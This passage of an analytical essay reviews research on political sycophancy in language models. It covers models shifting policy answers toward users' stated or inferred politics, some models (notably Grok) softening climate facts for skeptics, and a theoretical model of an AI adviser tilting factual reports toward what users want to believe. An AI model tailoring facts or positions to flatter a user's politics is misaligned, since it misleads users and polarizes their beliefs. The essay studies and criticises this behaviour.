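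The models also had much less room to move left than right, since a model already closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of questions can gain at most 23 to 30 percentage points. Based on the published ranges, the progressive introduction produced between a third and three-quarters of the largest possible shift to the left, and the conservative one produced between a third and nine-tenths of the largest possible shift to the right. Measured this way, the two effects look fairly similar.

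The distance measure makes the imbalance look bigger still. Here is an invented question with four options, ordered from left to right:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats choosing it | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans choosing it | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model's distance from Democrats if it chooses this | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Model's distance from Republicans if it chooses this | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

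Suppose a model normally picks option 2. If it moves one step left for a Democrat, its distance from Democrats stays at 0.25, so the study would record no accommodation. If it moves one step right for a Republican, its distance from Republicans falls by 0.13, so the study would record accommodation even though the step is the same size.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that there is a ceiling and use it to argue against a different explanation, that training has taught models to resist conservative cues. They point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). With six models, that correlation falls just short of significance at the 5% level. It is also partly arithmetic, because if every model ended up in the same place, those that started further left would have moved further. The experiment gives good evidence that answers move with the asker's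 politics, but little evidence that models are more sycophantic toward Republicans.

### Pleasing the asker or following an instruction

The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is ambiguous because a model could read it as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. In that case, a conservative answer would be imitation rather than flattery.

Törnberg and Schimmel think instruction-following explains some of the shift but not all of it. Their main evidence is that models usually picked the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted, even when the asker stated no identity. They infer that a model answering an ordinary political questionnaire may already be tailoring its answers to an imagined left-wing academic. If so, some of the leftward lean in earlier poll comparisons comes from the way researchers ask.

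That is possible, but a model that considers an answer correct may assume that the asker wants the correct answer. The models' descriptions of the imagined asker also give little support to the flattery explanation. In 94% of 353 descriptions, the asker was a researcher, pollster or something similar, but the models placed this person at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint of 4.

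Two other versions of the introduction give better evidence because they contain no request for a partisan's view. In these, the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. The answers still shifted in the same lopsided way, though by less. Claiming to be a university researcher changed the share of answers closer to Democrats by no more than five points.

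Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also avoided the ambiguous phrase. They gave models short biographies of invented users, followed by survey questions from the United States, Britain and Australia. On a five-point scale, the average answers given to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.83 to 1.48 for the open models. The user's race, gender, age and education affected answers far less than stated ideology did. Models therefore do adjust their answers to the user's politics, but the fall of 28 to 62 points probably overstates how much.

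Users can also reveal their politics without stating them. In the same study, swapping politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", made open models switch sides in 16.9% of question pairs and closed models in 4.2%. An economic example would be "estate tax" and "death tax", but the study's ten topics did not include taxes or trade.

### What happened to the economic answers

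Törnberg and Schimmel don't report results for economic questions separately. They classify 21 of the 62 Political Compass items as economic, of which 10 are left-leaning statements and 11 right-leaning. Most of these concern values, such as whether the rich are too highly taxed or whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment. The one item about trade, on whether protectionism is sometimes necessary, is among six that they treat as non-political, so it has no left or right direction.

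Even without separate results for the economic questions, some models' economic answers almost certainly changed. DeepSeek-R1's average score went from −1.26 to +0.73 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right) when the asker was a conservative Republican. If its 21 economic answers had stayed the same, its 35 answers on social questions would have had to move by an average of about 3.2 points out of a possible four. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives about 2.5 points, which is less conclusive.

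Because the items are mostly about values, these shifts make a model inconsistent but not necessarily wrong about economics.

### Identity without opinion, and opinion without identity

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separately tested how models respond when a user states a political identity, such as "I'm a conservative", and when a user states an opinion, such as an argument against a regulation. They had 13 models comment on 450 short, invented news reports. In one report, stricter air-quality rules had brought 22% more investment projects in renewable energy and raised manufacturers' compliance spending by 12%.

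Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. Others contained a first-person argument for one side, with no clue to who had written it. Some contained both, and some neither. Three other models, two of which were also among the 13, rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The table shows how much further right a model's comments were after a right-leaning signal than after a left-leaning one:

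| | User's identity only | User's opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across all 13 models, those that responded more to the user's identity tended to respond less to the user's opinion (rank correlation −0.76). A test that used only stated opinions would therefore make Kimi look independent, because its answers moved away from the user's opinion. The prompt's layout may partly explain this shift. The user's argument appeared below a news article under the heading "OPINION", so Kimi could have treated it as a column to criticize.

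The two signals together moved models by less than the sum of their separate effects. When they conflicted, models sometimes followed the user's identity over the argument. Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still shifted about seven points to the right when a user described as a committed conservative made a left-leaning argument. This could be a problem on economic questions, where many people disagree with their own party. A Republican who supports rent control might get a reply written for a Republican who doesn't.

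The study also measured emphasis by having the judging models flag comments that presented one side's facts or arguments and left out the other's. They flagged 9% of comments when the model was told nothing about the user, 20% when it was told the user's identity, 28% when it was told the user's opinion and 39% when it was told both. None of the four categories of bias covered false statements, so the study can't show whether models also changed the facts.

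Economic policy and welfare were two of the study's five subject areas, but the main results combine all five. The scores are also approximate. In a check on 100 comments, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings.

### Real histories and ChatGPT's memory

Few people tell a chatbot which party they support. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot as they normally would, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explain one policy the government could adopt on each of ten topics, including inflation, trade and taxes. For every topic, a model wrote one explanation with access to the student's history and one without. The students rated how close each explanation was to their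 own political views on a four-point scale.

Having the history made no significant difference on average, but when the model could infer a student's politics from it, the ratings were roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points higher than for students whose politics it couldn't infer. The history of someone who uses a chatbot mainly for statistics homework may not reveal much about their politics. When the researchers asked the models to describe each student's politics, the students found GPT-4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%.

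The students gave the two explanations different ratings about half the time, but the researchers did not compare pairs of explanations that were both written without any history. Even without a history, a model might happen to propose a tariff the first time and a trade agreement the second, and most people would rate those differently. The design captures which policy a model chooses, which is a matter of values and emphasis. A model could propose different policies to two students and describe both accurately. With only 38 pairs of explanations per topic, split between two models, it would also be hard to draw conclusions about trade or taxes alone.

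Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied how ChatGPT uses stored information about a user. They created one user with typically Republican views and one with typically Democratic views on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. They supplied these views either through custom instructions, a settings box where people describe themselves, or through ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. They did not include either user's party or views on economics.

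The economic content of the answers still differed. Asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended border barriers and fewer regulations on small businesses to the Republican user with custom instructions, and clean energy to the Democratic one. Asked about the world's biggest problems, it mentioned inequality to both, but stressed inflation and living costs to the Republican and access to health care, education and economic opportunity to the Democrat. These are differences in emphasis, and the researchers deliberately avoided questions with a single right answer.

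The study is small, so chance probably explains some of the differences. The researchers measured how many words pairs of answers had in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Republican user's answers with memory and with custom instructions had an average overlap of 0.23, about the same as the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers. But chance is unlikely to explain why the Republican's answers included border barriers and deregulation while the Democrat's included clean energy. On the effects of climate change, a more factual question, the answers were similar for all users.

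### When the question has a factual answer

The best evidence on factual claims comes from Timoneda's audit, whose simulated users revealed their views and pressed for an answer but never said which one they wanted. This table shows the average position on scales from 0 to 10, counting only the replies that took one:

| | Abortion, lowest and highest average for any type of user | Climate change, strong skeptic | Climate change, strong believer in the evidence |
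|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.82 to 8.40 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.09 to 8.21 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6.65 to 8.35 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.07 to 4.05 | 6.78 | 8.35 |

A score of 10 means that abortion should be legal in all cases or, on climate change, that warming is serious and caused by humans. DeepSeek gave its most strongly conservative users and its liberal users nearly opposite answers on abortion, but it gave climate skeptics almost the same answer as everyone else. Claude Opus 4.8 also hardly changed its answer on climate change. Its accommodation on abortion was more unusual, because it took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its replies to everyone else.

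Grok was the exception on facts. It averaged 9.64 on climate change when it knew nothing about the user, but about a quarter of its replies to skeptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Each time Grok was pressed for a direct answer, its accuracy rose by an average of 0.85 points. Gemma 4 rarely contradicted the evidence but avoided taking a position in almost half of its replies to skeptics. A skeptic might well prefer that to an argument, but it doesn't correct the mistaken belief.

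Most of these systems can evidently change their views on a moral question without changing their account of the facts. None of the studies included the factual question of who pays a tariff. The systems' answers to that question may change, because it has become partisan and their training data may contain many confident answers from each side.

Results like these can also become outdated quickly. When Timoneda gave the abortion script to the older Grok 3, it accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

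### An adviser who wants to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, analyzes the problem with a theoretical model. In the model, an AI adviser has more information than the user about some fact that matters to the user. The adviser's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

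A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows what happens. Suppose the fact is the percentage of a tariff's cost that American buyers pay, and the adviser reports

message = 0.75 × the truth + 0.25 × what the user would like to believe.

A supporter of the tariff would like the figure to be 20%, and an opponent would like it to be 100%.

| | Supporter hears | Opponent hears |
|---|---|---|
| True figure is 80% | 65% | 85% |
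| True figure is 40% | 35% | 55% |

Users who take the message at face value end up 20 points apart on a factual question after consulting the same adviser. In Egorov and Sonin's model, accommodating people's politics distorts their factual beliefs and polarizes them in this way.

More sophisticated users expect the tilt and correct for it. They still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the message varies less with the truth. In the example, a 40-point difference in the true figure changes the message by only 30 points. A user who knew the exact formula could recover the true figure, but if the message is at all vague, the smaller difference is harder to detect. Egorov and Sonin also find that greater sophistication helps users interpret the adviser's messages but can make the messages themselves worse, while users who start out better informed get more informative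 and less slanted advice.

The most surprising result, which concerns echo chambers, is that the distortion does the least damage when people's beliefs already match their politics and the most when the two diverge. For example, it would be more harmful to a supporter of tariffs who suspects that American buyers pay for them, and who might have learned something from an undistorted answer.

A better experiment would vary a user's political preferences and prior beliefs independently. Egorov and Sonin show that this lets researchers estimate how closely an AI's advice follows the truth, even if they can't change the truth itself. Fu and colleagues came close by separating identity from opinion, but an opinion about a policy mixes what someone wants with what they think is true. To separate these, a prompt would have to say something like "I support the tariff, but I think Americans will pay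 most of it."

Nobody has yet estimated the size of this distortion for economic advice, and it may be smaller than the benefit of having a well-informed adviser. In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), using a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarized and improved their accuracy on tasks with an objective answer. The researchers suggest that the AI supplied useful information and considerations that people would otherwise have neglected, and that this outweighed the flattery. Only six of 249 experts predicted both that a sycophantic AI would reduce polarization and that the sycophancy itself would increase it.

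### Arguing for the economists' view

In all these experiments, the model could respond to the user's politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the reverse, how users respond to what they believe are the model's politics. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that the researchers classify as economic misconceptions. These were that:

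- the federal government should balance its budget as a household does;
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing;
- every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen;
- trade deficits are bad because they cost factories and jobs;
- tax cuts pay for themselves;
- buying American makes the country wealthier.

Each participant discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, for three rounds. The researchers told it to argue for the consensus among academic economists as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. The researchers gave it the participant's answer but not the party they favored, so it couldn't tailor its arguments to that party unless the participant mentioned it.

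Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party. A stronger version added facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike. All the information was true, but the researchers chose different facts for Democrats and Republicans.

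| | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 | 23% |
| Same warning, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

Without a warning, 34% of participants abandoned the misconception entirely, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. A general caution that AI can be biased, with no mention of a party, had almost no effect. The effect of the stronger warning didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between the six topics.

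ChatGPT was much more persuasive here than the single sentence about expert agreement in Sapienza and Zingales's experiment. Three rounds of argument give people reasons as well as an authority. But the ChatGPT experiment had no group that answered the questions twice without discussing them. Some people who agree with a statement the first time will agree less the second time even without a discussion, so part of the 1.20 fall in agreement may not be due to persuasion. If 0.30 of it would have happened anyway, the stronger warning reduced persuasion by 38% instead of 28%.

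The researchers also used ChatGPT to determine what the consensus was. This is reasonable for rent control, but whether the government *should* balance its budget is partly a question of values, so someone can disagree with most economists about it without misunderstanding anything.

The transcripts show little sign that warned participants stopped paying attention or dismissed what ChatGPT told them, two reactions DiGiuseppe and Robison had thought possible. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more than those who had read no warning.
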